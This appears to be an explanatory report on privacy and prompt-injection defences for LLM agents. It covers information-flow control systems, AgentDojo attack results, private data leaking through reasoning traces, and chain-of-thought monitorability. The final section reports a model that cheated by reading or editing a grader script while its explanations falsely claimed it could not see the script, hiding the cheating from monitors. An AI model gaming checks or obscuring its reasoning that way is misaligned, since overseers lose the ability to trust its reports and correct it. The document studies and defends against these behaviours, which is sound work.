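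A long record can still do most of its harm through a few bits. If an attacker already has an encrypted copy of the list, a 256-bit key would unlock all of it, and at twenty bits a day the key would leak in thirteen days. A medical file may run to hundreds of pages, but one diagnosis could account for most of the harm. Even a single bit from the list of phone numbers could be damaging if the company were an addiction clinic and the bit revealed whether a particular person was a customer.

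Schroeder de Witt suggests working on agents' incentives and on what they know in common, though he admits it is unclear which tools could change their common knowledge. For many everyday releases, a designer can instead decide in advance which fact may leave, and keep all other secrets from the component that releases it. In the plumber's case, a few lines of ordinary code could read the balance and the invoice and choose between two payment dates. The plumber would still learn up to one bit about the balance, but he could not learn a diagnosis that way, because the code would not have read the medical file.

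## How much usefulness does isolation cost?

The few lines of code that choose the plumber's payment date work because the designer knew the task in advance. A general assistant has to handle requests nobody planned for, often several in one session. Under information-flow control, each document it reads can limit what it may do next.

### Why restrictions accumulate

A session's label can stay the same or get stricter, but it never relaxes by itself. Suppose a basic planner checks the bank balance, which only the user and her accountant may read. After that, it can email only those two people. If it then opens a doctor's letter that only the user may read, it can't email the accountant either. The same rule applies to trust, so reading one untrusted web page can stop the planner from using the payment tool for the rest of the session.

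*APPA* proves that reading more data can never unblock a call that failed for one of these reasons. It also shows that the tightening has a floor. If U is the set of possible readers and T is the list of trust levels, the label can tighten at most

|U| + |T| − 1

times. For five people and two trust levels, that is six times. By then nobody may read what the agent writes, and the agent has the lowest level of trust. It can keep running, but there is little it can usefully do.

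Isolation may block a message that has nothing to do with the secret. In one task from Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios that APPA's designers wrote, an agent has to confirm that an employee's personnel record is on file and then send a routine update to the whole company. The update uses nothing from the record, but a simple label check blocks it because the record is in the agent's context. Starting a fresh session for each request would avoid this, but the agent would then forget what the user had just told it.

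### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Accumulation does less damage in data-independent tasks, which the agent can plan without reading the data. Costa and colleagues give a formal definition. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences, each made up of tool calls and a final reply, that complete the task when the datastore is d. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for every datastore the task allows:

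⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅

"Forward my latest email to my accountant" is data independent, because the agent fetches the email and forwards it regardless of what it contains. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data dependent, because the list might include paying the plumber or booking a dentist, and no single sequence of calls would handle both. The planner therefore has to read the list, and if the list is untrusted, the policy then blocks the payment to the plumber.

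### AgentDojo and the FIDES results

Most of the published measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 that simulates an assistant's tools and data. The version in *SPA* has 97 user tasks in four suites: office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. It has 949 test cases that each pair a task with an attack, where an email, file or web page contains an attacker's instruction. Researchers report the share of user tasks that the agent completes, called *utility*, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

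In 2025, Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic planner on the benchmark. With policy checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner on average using GPT-4o, and 16% more using o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. With checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer, because it works with variables and a quarantined model. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack that its designers counted. They excluded two attacks as outside the policies' scope. According to Garby and colleagues, the benchmark counts one of these as successful if a hotel review is simply quoted word for word.

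These comparisons show that hiding data recovers some usefulness, but not how much the checks reduce it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, from the same research group, measures that reduction. With GPT-4o, a basic planner completed 72.2% of tasks when every call was allowed, but only 38.4% without making a call that broke the policy. FIDES completed 50.3% under the same condition, recovering about a third of the loss.

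### The banking tests of LLMbda and CaMeL

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, their LLMbda agent, on the banking suite in 2026. The suite has 16 tasks and nine attacks for each. They ran every combination three times on each of three models, which makes 1,296 attacked runs. They also reran CaMeL on two of the models, with its policy checks off and then on:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
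| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

(The attack totals for CaMeL are lower because some of its runs did not finish.)

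Turning on CaMeL's checks nearly halved its utility. Garby and colleagues cite a similar drop for TypeGuard, an agent system written in Haskell, which completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

The checks had few attacks left to stop, because CaMeL writes its plan before it reads any untrusted data. Even without the checks, only five of its 622 completed attack runs succeeded. Garby and colleagues estimate that 97 of the 144 banking pairs need a tool call or file read that would never appear in the plan for the user's task. For instance, an attack that needs a money transfer fails if the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions. The other 47 pairs better test the checks. Both successful attacks on Randori were among them, so 2 successes in the 423 runs on those pairs is the more informative figure.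 Repeating the same pair three times adds little independent evidence, and a perfect score on 47 pairs is statistically compatible with a resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

Randori, whose checks are always on, completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with checks on, partly because Randori's generated programs are allowed to endorse untrusted data. Three of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, which the policy forbids unless the program endorses the file. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the number of tasks Randori completed fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5, still well above CaMeL's 18. Randori also enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which could explain some of the remaining gap. The confidence intervals overlap because there were only 16 distinct tasks.

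### Figures that do not compare

FIDES's 50.3% and Randori's 75% are not directly comparable. The FIDES figure covers four suites with GPT-4o, while the Randori figure covers only banking, with GPT-5.2, a different policy and permission to endorse. The CaMeL figures come from a rival group's reruns.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* identifies another mismatch in earlier papers, including the group's own. Those papers scored protected agents on what they could do without human approval, but compared them with unprotected agents that were allowed to take every action. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person before consequential actions, so the comparison leaves out the approvals that an unprotected agent also needs.

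Low attack success rates on AgentDojo are also weaker evidence that a defence works than they once were. In APPA's tests on 160 office episodes without any defence, GPT-5.6 Luna never followed the injected instructions, whereas GPT-4o followed them 31% of the time. A defence tested on a recent model can therefore show a zero attack success rate without having stopped any attacks. APPA's evaluation uses other benchmarks partly for this reason, and partly because AgentDojo tasks usually end soon after the agent reads something, so they rarely test whether it can still do useful work afterwards.

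### Disposable branches

APPA, which dates from July 2026, lets an agent read restricted data in a temporary branch of its session. Suppose that an agent has to read a public bug report and then update an internal database:

1. Before reading the report, the agent opens a child branch and fixes the form of the answer: a ticket number, a severity from a list and a component from a list.
2. The child starts with the parent's conversation and the parent's label. If it started with a clean label, it could release secrets that the parent had already read.
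3. The child reads the report and its label becomes untrusted, while the parent's label stays as it was.
4. The program checks that the answer fits the form, passes it to the parent and throws away the child's conversation.

As with the restricted types in FIDES, the form allows no free text, but a malicious report can still make the child choose the wrong severity. The parent therefore keeps its old label only if the company deploying the agent has decided to trust answers of this form. For a secret, the company also has to decide who may read the answer. Throwing away the branch doesn't undo actions the child has already taken, such as sending an email.

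When APPA blocks a call, it also lists the steps that would make the call acceptable, such as completing a prerequisite, removing personal details from a document, moving a read into a branch, or getting approval that covers only that call.

The designers ran Bench-Corp five times with each combination of three models and two system prompts, one of which encouraged the agent to obey instructions in documents. With APPA, the agent completed 535 of 600 runs (89%) and no attack succeeded. With an open policy, it completed 546 (91%), but 197 attacks succeeded. In a further test with GPT-5.6 Luna, utility fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without the remedies, so most of the usefulness came from giving the agent these ways to get around a block.

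Bench-Corp is a favourable test, since the designers built its scenarios to exercise APPA's mechanisms. On AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 existing tasks written by others, APPA again stopped every attack but completed only 510 of 720 runs (71%), compared with 648 (90%) for an unprotected agent. APPA therefore lowered the completion rate by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 2 on Bench-Corp. About two in five of APPA's failures came from three tasks in which a correct answer in the restricted form usually lacked the exact phrase that the scorer required, though a user might have been happy with the answer.

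*APPA* also reports that FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp runs and that attacks succeeded in 26% to 35%. But APPA's designers configured FIDES themselves, and their policies did not express several rules that the benchmark tests, such as sending a message only once. They rightly limit the finding to those configurations.

### Reusing results across queries

A persistent assistant can accumulate untrusted content over days as well as within a session. Suppose that on Monday a user asks the assistant to find the plumber's invoice and keep the details, then on Tuesday says, "Pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." If the program put the stored invoice back into the planner's context, a hidden instruction that failed on Monday could take effect on Tuesday.

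SPA, from August 2026, stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description, such as the type of data and why the agent obtained it. For each request, the planner writes one complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then follows the labels through the plan, including both branches of every condition, and rejects the whole plan if any call could break the policy. The planner gets no second attempt, which avoids the leak through retries that affects CaMeL. If the plan passes, ordinary code runs it and fetches the stored values, with their original labels, only when a step needs them.

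*SPA* tests this with gpt-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, which splits the same 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests:

| | AgentDojo | AgentDojo-MQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility, flow control off | 53.0% | 62.5% |
| Utility, flow control on | 29.0% | 35.3% |
| Successful attacks, flow control off | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Successful attacks, flow control on | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The isolated memory worked well. When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without flow control and 89.9% with it. Hiding the stored values from the planner lowered utility by about 3 points, from 65.9% to 62.5%, while flow control lowered it by 27 points on the same tasks.

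For example, the account number for Tuesday's payment came from the plumber's email, so it is untrusted, and a payment tool that requires trusted inputs will refuse it even if the plumber is honest. On AgentDojo, the checker rejected about 53% of runs, usually for this kind of reason. Costa and colleagues avoided many such refusals in their FIDES tests by ignoring the labels on a call's arguments, which risks letting an attacker choose the account. The SPA paper suggests less drastic changes, such as labelling each field separately, setting different requirements for different arguments, or endorsing a value after an explicit check.

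The designers acknowledge that the attack they used only weakly tests delayed attacks, in which a malicious instruction would stay in memory and take effect later. Two of the recorded successes with flow control on were travel tasks in which SPA had already rejected the plan.

### Planning with fewer approvals

Prudentia, the policy-aware planner built on FIDES, dates from February 2026. Before deciding whether to open a variable, it is instructed to explain why it needs the data and list the calls it will make afterwards. If none of those calls is consequential, it can open the variable and accept the stricter label. Otherwise, it can ask the user to endorse the data first.

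*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* measures how many AgentDojo tasks each planner completes without needing any approval. For comparison, the second column gives the basic planner's score when a person approves everything:

| Model | Basic, unlimited approvals | Basic with labels, none | FIDES, none | Prudentia, none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
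| o3-mini | 62.5% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks alone as the basic planner did with a person approving every request. With GPT-4o, it did worse than FIDES. Planning around a policy seems to require a capable model, which suggests that isolation may reduce usefulness less as models improve.

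Prudentia also needed fewer approvals. Across the tasks that each agent completed with GPT-5, it needed 7 on average, compared with 41 for FIDES and 52 for an agent that asks before every consequential action. On WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. But every WASP task is data independent, since the user only wants to post a comment or upvote a post.

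The extra planning uses more computing. With GPT-4o, the estimated cost of a banking task rose from about 0.4 cents for a basic planner with labels to 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. Prudentia's cost is about ten times the basic planner's, but still small compared with the value of a minute of the user's time.

### Will users approve their way past the checks?

One objection to strict policies is that users will not tolerate them. Users may turn the checks off if the assistant refuses half their requests, or approve prompts without reading them if the prompts are constant. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* cites research on the second problem, which it calls confirmation fatigue.

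The designs do reduce the temptation. Turning off the checks would gain a user about 2 points of utility on Bench-Corp, compared with 24 for SPA on AgentDojo. Seven prompts are also easier to read carefully than 52. But none of these studies tested real users. Prudentia's figures assume that a person approves every flagged call in a successful, harmless run and refuses every call that comes from an attack, and the objection is that real users may not do this.

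Fewer prompts can also mean that each one matters more. If a user endorses a malicious to-do list, one careless click lets through every action on it. The two successful attacks on Randori had a similar cause, although a program, not a person, endorsed the file. Approving a single exact call, as in APPA, limits the damage from a mistake but brings back some of the interruptions.

Some approval prompts will remain however good the planning is. Labels can show that an attacker did not influence a payment, but not that the model understood the user correctly, and a company may also need a person's approval for legal reasons. The Prudentia paper leaves the wording of prompts to future work and suggests showing where the data came from. A trial that mixed a few harmless fake attacks into employees' normal approval requests would show how often people catch them.

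## Can a model's reasoning be kept apart from its answer?

Someone who approves the assistant's email to the plumber sees the email, but she may not see the trace of the model's reasoning about what to write. That trace probably includes her balance. If the product sends its traces to the log-storage firm, the balance leaks even though the email is harmless. Keeping the two channels apart is difficult because the same model writes both, one right after the other.

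### Why the marker is not a boundary

A reasoning model generates its trace, then a marker that ends the trace, then its answer. The surrounding program looks for the marker and treats the text before it as reasoning and the text after it as the answer. Let x be everything in the context at the start, z the trace and y the answer. The probability of the whole output is

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

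In the last factor, the answer depends on both x and z, so the model can copy the balance into the answer from the bank's data, which is part of x, or from its own calculation in z. The marker does not prevent either. Under the labelling rules of FIDES, the trace and the answer would both inherit the context's secret label.

The model generates the marker that ends its reasoning, so it can omit the marker or keep reasoning after it. In a test in *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) supplied a finished, empty reasoning trace so that the model would go straight to its answer. In one example, the model started reasoning anyway, wrote that the user was 34, and then refused to reveal the user's age.

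### Private data in the trace

The main experiment used 20 invented user profiles, each with 26 fields such as name, age and health conditions. In each prompt, the model received a profile, one of eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant table, and a question about whether to share one of the fields. Only some of the fields suited each task. The prompt also included an instruction to use placeholders instead of private values in the reasoning. Combining every profile, field and task made 4,160 prompts.

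The eight reasoning models largely ignored the instruction about placeholders. Seven used placeholders in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 used them in 5%. Private data appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model. The data leaks only if someone without permission can read the trace, so this range measures how much careless logging or a successful attack could expose.

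Reasoning also appeared in the answers. Green and colleagues searched the answers for phrases that typically open a reasoning trace, such as "Okay," and found them in 5.55% of outputs on average and 26.4% for the worst model. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder correctly and refused to give the user's age, but then resumed reasoning after the marker and stated the age where the user would have seen it.

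An attacker can also deliberately make a model repeat its reasoning in its answer. In an average of 24.7% of cases, an instruction to repeat the reasoning, injected at the end of the prompt, exposed at least one private field that a similar attack on the system prompt had not. Hiding the reasoning trace would not necessarily stop this, because the stolen text appears in the answer.

To see why models leak, the researchers read 100 cases of private data in traces and 100 in answers. About three-quarters of the trace cases were recall, in which the model was asked about a field and wrote down its value. The leaks in answers had more varied causes. In about 40% the model misjudged what the task required, and in 11% it shared data only because someone had asked. Only 9% came from reasoning that ran on into the answer, so better separation at the marker would have prevented few of the leaks in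 answers.

### The cost of anonymising the trace

Green and colleagues also tried removing the private data before the model could use it. In their method, RANA, the model reasons as usual, a detector replaces each private value in the trace with a placeholder, and the model then writes its answer from the edited trace. Across the eight models, the share of appropriate fields that the model disclosed fell by about 8 percentage points, and the share of cases without an inappropriate disclosure rose by about 3. The effect varied a good deal between models:

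| Model | Appropriate fields shared, before and after | Cases with no inappropriate disclosure, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Llama-70B | 85% → 70% | 89% → 92% |
| s1.1-32B | 86% → 83% | 68% → 78% |
| QwQ-32B | 80% → 78% | 87% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% → 66% | 95% → 95% |

Putting placeholders only in the reasoning trace, z, made no difference to the privacy of answers from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. A further test found that both models consistently took personal data from the prompt when the prompt and the trace disagreed.

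These tests used only models with openly available weights, because many commercial services do not return raw traces. Most of the models are now old. Newer studies find the same problem in more recent models, but they count leaks differently, so their percentages are not comparable.

### Auditing one channel

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies secrets that no single source contains but that an agent can infer by combining several. In one example, an agent prepares an expense report using a restaurant charge, a calendar entry, a recruiter's contact card and a search about non-compete clauses. Together, these suggest that the user is looking for another job, and the agent includes this in the report to her manager, even though the report didn't need it and nobody had attacked the system.

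The researchers built 1,000 synthetic tasks of this kind and ran them on Qwen3-32B, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash with reasoning turned on. They then checked each trace and each answer separately for the sensitive conclusion:

| | Answer leaks | Answer does not leak | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Trace leaks** | 2,855 | 440 | 3,295 |
| **Trace does not leak** | 402 | 303 | 705 |
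| **Total** | 3,257 | 743 | 4,000 |

An auditor who read only the answers would pass 743 outputs, but 440 of those (59%) have the conclusion in the trace. Reading only the traces would be little better, since 402 of the 705 traces without the conclusion (57%) come with an answer that contains it. In those 402 cases, the model presumably draws the conclusion while writing the answer, because the tool results are still in its context.

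The two kinds of leak are also less closely connected than a reader might infer from the large number in the first cell. Each channel leaks so often that about 2,683 outputs would leak in both even if the two kinds of leak were independent within each model. The actual figure is only 172 higher, so the absence of a leak in the trace is weak evidence that the answer has none.

The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because language models judged the outputs. People who checked a sample agreed with the models about 90% of the time, so judging errors could account for some of the outputs that appear to leak in only one channel. Qiao and colleagues also designed every task to contain a secret that the agent could infer, so the totals don't measure how often leaks happen in ordinary use.

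### Fewer leaks in answers, more exposure overall

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, November 2026) reports that turning reasoning on lowered the share of leaking answers from 89.4% to 81.4%. The study shows why measuring only the answers can mislead a developer, who would count this drop as an improvement.

The tests put three people's invented records in the model's instructions, along with a rule that each person may receive only their own data. The logged-in user then tried to get someone else's data. A particularly effective request stated a wrong social security number for the other person and asked the model to correct it. The study counted a record as exposed if an identifying detail appeared in either the answer or the reasoning trace.

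Turning reasoning on cut leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its outputs exposed a record in either the reasoning or the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked in its answers, yet half of its outputs exposed records. For Apertus 8B, reasoning raised leaks in answers from 69% to 79%, and total exposure reached 87%. By contrast, Gemma 4 31B exposed a record in only 3% of outputs.

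Green and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when they forced models to reason for longer. Lengthening the reasoning trace from 175 to 1,050 tokens (words or parts of words) reduced the rate of inappropriate disclosures in answers by about 10 percentage points, but raised the rate of private data in traces by about 12 points. The models also withheld more of the data they should have shared.

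Reasoning can make a secret easier to infer from an answer, even if the answer contains no identifying detail. Otroshi Shahreza had a user ask whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of people with a diagnosis and 25% of people without one. Most people without a diagnosis got a plain "no", so a refusal was evidence of a diagnosis. The reasoning trace shows that the model looked up the diagnosis before deciding to refuse, which is an implicit flow like the choice between two drafts to the plumber.

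A reasoning trace can also become input, because some systems keep earlier reasoning in the conversation. Otroshi Shahreza cites OpenAI's documentation as an example. In one test, the other person's record was deleted after the first exchange, so it remained only in the earlier trace. The user then asked what the model had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations, while Olmo 3.1 32B Think did so in none of 138. Even a low rate matters, because the designer may believe that deleting the record removed it from the system.

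### What the remedies change

Some remedies change what the trace contains, others change who sees it, and a few change what the model has in view when it writes the answer:

| Remedy | Is the secret in the original trace? | Can the part that writes the answer read the secret? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct the model to leave it out | Less often, if the model complies | Yes |
| Filter the trace before displaying it | Yes | Yes |
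| Anonymise the trace before the answer (RANA) | Yes, until the detector removes it | Yes, from the prompt |
| Hide or summarise the trace | Yes | Yes |
| Use different weights for trace and answer | Less often, if training works | Yes |
| Use separate contexts with a restricted exit | Yes | No |

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, but they work poorly on reasoning traces. When Otroshi Shahreza added a sentence forbidding personal data in the reasoning, leaks that appeared only in the trace did not fall significantly in any model. Instructions seem to work better on answers. Qiao and colleagues tried three privacy prompts, and with reasoning on, the best one reduced leaks in answers from 81.4% to 69.8%, although the agents also completed slightly fewer tasks. With reasoning off, the best prompt reduced leaks by less than three percentage points. Perhaps the models need the extra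 text to work out what the rule requires. If so, the trace would help protect privacy in the answer even though it can leak personal data itself.

### Filtering the trace

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, March 2026) compared several filters on the outputs of six models. The researchers put 11 kinds of invented personal data into prompts and asked for it either directly or with a request for step-by-step reasoning. The models revealed it in 52.3% of the direct tests and 86.3% of the step-by-step ones. Some of that difference may come from the wording, because the step-by-step prompt also asked for a different output format. The models wrote their reasoning in these tests because the prompt requested it, and it may differ from the trace that a model produces by default.

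The filters then tried to detect the leaks:

| Filter | Share of leaks caught | Risk-weighted score (best possible is 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple patterns, such as "@" for an email address | 41% | 0.63 |
| Small classifier based on word counts | 32% | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2, a model that finds names and similar details | 56% | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as a judge | 49% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as a judge | 85% | 0.74 |

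The risk-weighted score counts both missed leaks and false alarms, and gives a card number nine times the weight of a name. Opus caught the most leaks, but GLiNER2 was better at catching the most damaging ones.

No filter was best for every model. Opus scored above 0.99 on the outputs of Llama and Mixtral but only 0.26 on those of DeepSeek-R1, where simple patterns scored highest, at 0.64. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's long reasoning disguises the data by rewording it. This is only a guess, and it doesn't fit well with their method, which counted a leak only when the original value appeared word for word. For the same reason, their scores don't show whether a filter would catch a reworded value such as "a little over four thousand". A company would need to test its filter on the model it uses, and again whenever the model changes.

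Filtering the displayed trace does not protect the answer, because the model generates the answer from its unfiltered reasoning. RANA avoids this by filtering the trace before the model generates the answer, but the original data is still in the prompt.

### Hiding or summarising the trace

According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), most major providers no longer send developers the model's raw reasoning trace. They send an encrypted copy of it, with at most a heavily condensed summary in readable text. The developer's program stores the encrypted copy and returns it with the next request, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without the provider having to store it. As of July 2026, no provider had described the encryption in detail.

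GPT-5.4 mini, for example, returns summaries of its hidden reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* that these summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens, roughly a quarter of the length of the reasoning. They could work out the length of the reasoning because the service reports how many reasoning tokens it charges for, so a trace's length is visible even when its text is fully hidden.

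Hiding the trace reduces the number of people who can read it, which helps when it contains another patient's diagnosis. But users lose a way to check the model's work. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, point out that a correct answer can come from unsound reasoning, and that nobody can detect this without the trace. Their experiments also suggest that hiding is incomplete, because frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, can produce text that resembles their reasoning outside the channel reserved for it. On a closed model, outsiders cannot check how closely this text matches the hidden trace.

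Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden reasoning can be reconstructed from the text that remains visible. They trained a model on traces from a weaker reasoning model, then gave it only the question, the answer and, in some tests, a summary of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces are available for comparison, the reconstructions scored about 53 out of 100 for overlap in wording when the model had a summary and 49 when it did not. A model prompted to do the same without this training scored 35 with a summary and 38 without.

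The reconstructions were also useful for training. A small Llama model trained on reconstructed GPT-5.4 mini reasoning solved 52.4% of the problems in a maths test, compared with 16.4% when trained on the summaries and answers alone. A later paper, *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), warns that training on traces from a single model may not carry over well to other models that reason differently.

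For a company worried about competitors copying its model, this is evidence that hiding the trace is not enough. It says much less about private data. Zhang and colleagues wanted reasoning that would teach another model, whether or not it matched the original, and they did not test whether reconstruction could recover a secret. There is also a limit on what it could recover. Let S be a secret, V the visible text and ẑ the reconstructed trace. If the reconstructing model has no other source of information about the secret, then

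I(S; ẑ) ≤ I(S; V)

where I is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. Reconstruction can draw out what the visible text already implies, but it cannot add to it. Given only an email that offers to pay on Friday, a reconstruction might include a confident calculation with a balance of £3,900. The number would be invented, although the choice of Friday could still reveal something about the real one.

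The main risk is the visible summary of the model's reasoning. If it mentions that £4,210 covers the invoice, a reader learns the secret without having to reconstruct the reasoning trace. The summary needs the same confidentiality label as the trace, unless a checked release process has removed the secret.

### Separate components for reasoning and answering

Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, used separate *adapters* for the reasoning and the answer. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a program can attach to a model and remove. Their method, Staged Decoding, uses one adapter while the model writes the reasoning trace and swaps it for another when the trace ends. The first adapter was trained on instructions about how to reason, such as using bullet points or imitating Einstein, and the second is whichever adapter best followed instructions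 in answers.

None of the training examples concerned privacy. The researchers expected that a model which follows instructions in its reasoning would also follow an instruction to keep secrets out of it. They tested six models with up to 14 billion parameters, using tasks in which the model may reveal information only to a user who gives the right password. It was never allowed to put the password or the information in its trace. The results for Qwen3 14B show both the benefit and the cost:

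| Measure | Original model | Staged Decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy score for traces | 11.8% | 90.0% |
| Privacy score for answers | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Information correctly revealed to authorised users | 73.3% | 83.1% |
| Maths problems solved | 45.0% | 28.0% |

(The privacy score is 100% minus the leak rate.)

This effect on traces is much larger than any plain instruction achieved. But the maths score fell for every model tested, and the smallest model became less private on the password tasks. On a second set of tasks, Phi 4 14B leaked far less private data in its traces but more in its answers, whose privacy score fell from 97% to 82%. Puerto and colleagues think that their small training set explains some of the damage and that a provider could do better with more data. They searched only for exact matches, so a model that learned to paraphrase a secret would have scored well.

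Staged Decoding uses two adapters but does not isolate the answer. The second adapter continues from the same prompt x and trace z, so the answer y still depends on both. If the first adapter writes the balance into the trace, the second can copy it. The method improves behaviour in each stage but does not limit what passes between them.

Such a limit requires separate contexts, as in the two-model pattern. A quarantined model could reason about the balance for as long as it liked and return only a payment date, and a second model would write the email without seeing the trace. If d is the date and v the invoice, the second model generates its text from

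p(y | v, d)

so the reasoning can affect the email only through the date. The first model's trace still needs protection from logs and support staff, and sharing weights between the two models raises the separate question of whether training one changes the other.

The design suits the email because the plumber needs only a date. It would not work as well if the user asked why she couldn't afford a holiday, since a useful answer would have to include many of the figures in the trace. She is allowed to see those figures, so the assistant can use one context for both the reasoning and the answer, and the designer can concentrate on who else receives the trace.

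## Does training on the answer change the reasoning?

The balance in the assistant's reasoning trace is a privacy risk but also useful evidence. If the assistant offers to pay the plumber at the end of the month, a developer can read in the trace that it chose that date because the balance was low. If the assistant used the balance without writing about it, the developer would lose that explanation.

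Such explanations matter more when a model misbehaves. *Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes in its trace that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out (OpenAI, 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

### Why developers keep graders away from the trace

Developers train reasoning models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a *grader* (often another language model) scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader reads the trace and takes off points for bad intentions, the model can raise its score by leaving those intentions out of the trace and misbehaving anyway.

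OpenAI says in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that its earlier research showed this can happen, so it has a policy against grading traces. ("CoT" means chain of thought, another name for the trace.) In September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines say automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

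*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes developers' hope that a trace may contain information that training teaches the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. The trace can serve this purpose only if training on the answer doesn't change it. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on the answer can also change the trace, even though the grader never reads the trace. They call this *feedback spillover* in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference.

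### A puzzle with a false answer key

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) reports the group's first experiments, which showed spillover. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to find the size of the largest island in a grid, where an island is a connected group of 1s surrounded by 0s. The model submitted its answer by running a script that compared it with a stored number. But the researchers had added a random amount to the stored number, so the correct answer always failed. The model could pass only by reading the number in the script or changing the script to accept any answer.

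The model also wrote a short explanation of each command. A second language model judged these explanations and took off points if they revealed that the first model was reading the script. The judge never saw the trace or the commands.

In the discussion under *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, the researchers gave examples of how the traces changed. In one trace from early in training, the model noted that the script set the answer to 7, then checked the grid. In later traces, it worked through the puzzle again without mentioning the script. The model was still cheating, and in most attempts its explanation claimed that it could not see the script, even though it had opened the script in the same turn. The model passed 82.6% of the time with the penalty, compared with 93.8% without it.

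### Where the two causes come from

The formula for the training update shows why this happens. As before, let x be the context, z the trace and y the answer. The grader's reward has two parts:

R(y) = T(y) − P(y)

T is the reward for completing the task, and P is the penalty for whatever the developer wants to keep out of the answer. Both depend only on y. In REINFORCE, the simple training method that the group used, the program samples a trace and an answer, then moves the weights in the direction

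R(y) ∇ log p(z, y | x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, so ∇ log p(z, y | x) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of this trace and answer. A positive reward makes them more likely next time, and a negative reward makes them less likely. Because p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), the logarithm splits the update into one part for the trace and one for the answer:

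R(y) ∇ log p(z | x) + R(y) ∇ log p(y | x, z)

Substituting T − P for R shows that the penalty appears in both parts:

−P(y) ∇ log p(z | x) and −P(y) ∇ log p(y | x, z)

The first term makes a trace less likely if a penalised answer followed it. The group calls this *conditional* spillover because it comes from the answer's dependence on the trace.

Suppose a developer takes off one point whenever the assistant's email to the plumber mentions the balance. Half of the traces mention the balance, and 40% of the emails that follow them mention it too. After the other traces, only 10% of emails do. The average penalty is therefore 0.4 points for the first kind of trace and 0.1 for the second. If both kinds lead to a suitable payment date equally often, training will make the second kind more common, although the grader has read only emails. (If the average penalty were the same after every trace,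 the effect would average out to zero. The probabilities of all the traces must add up to 1, so training cannot make every one of them less likely.)

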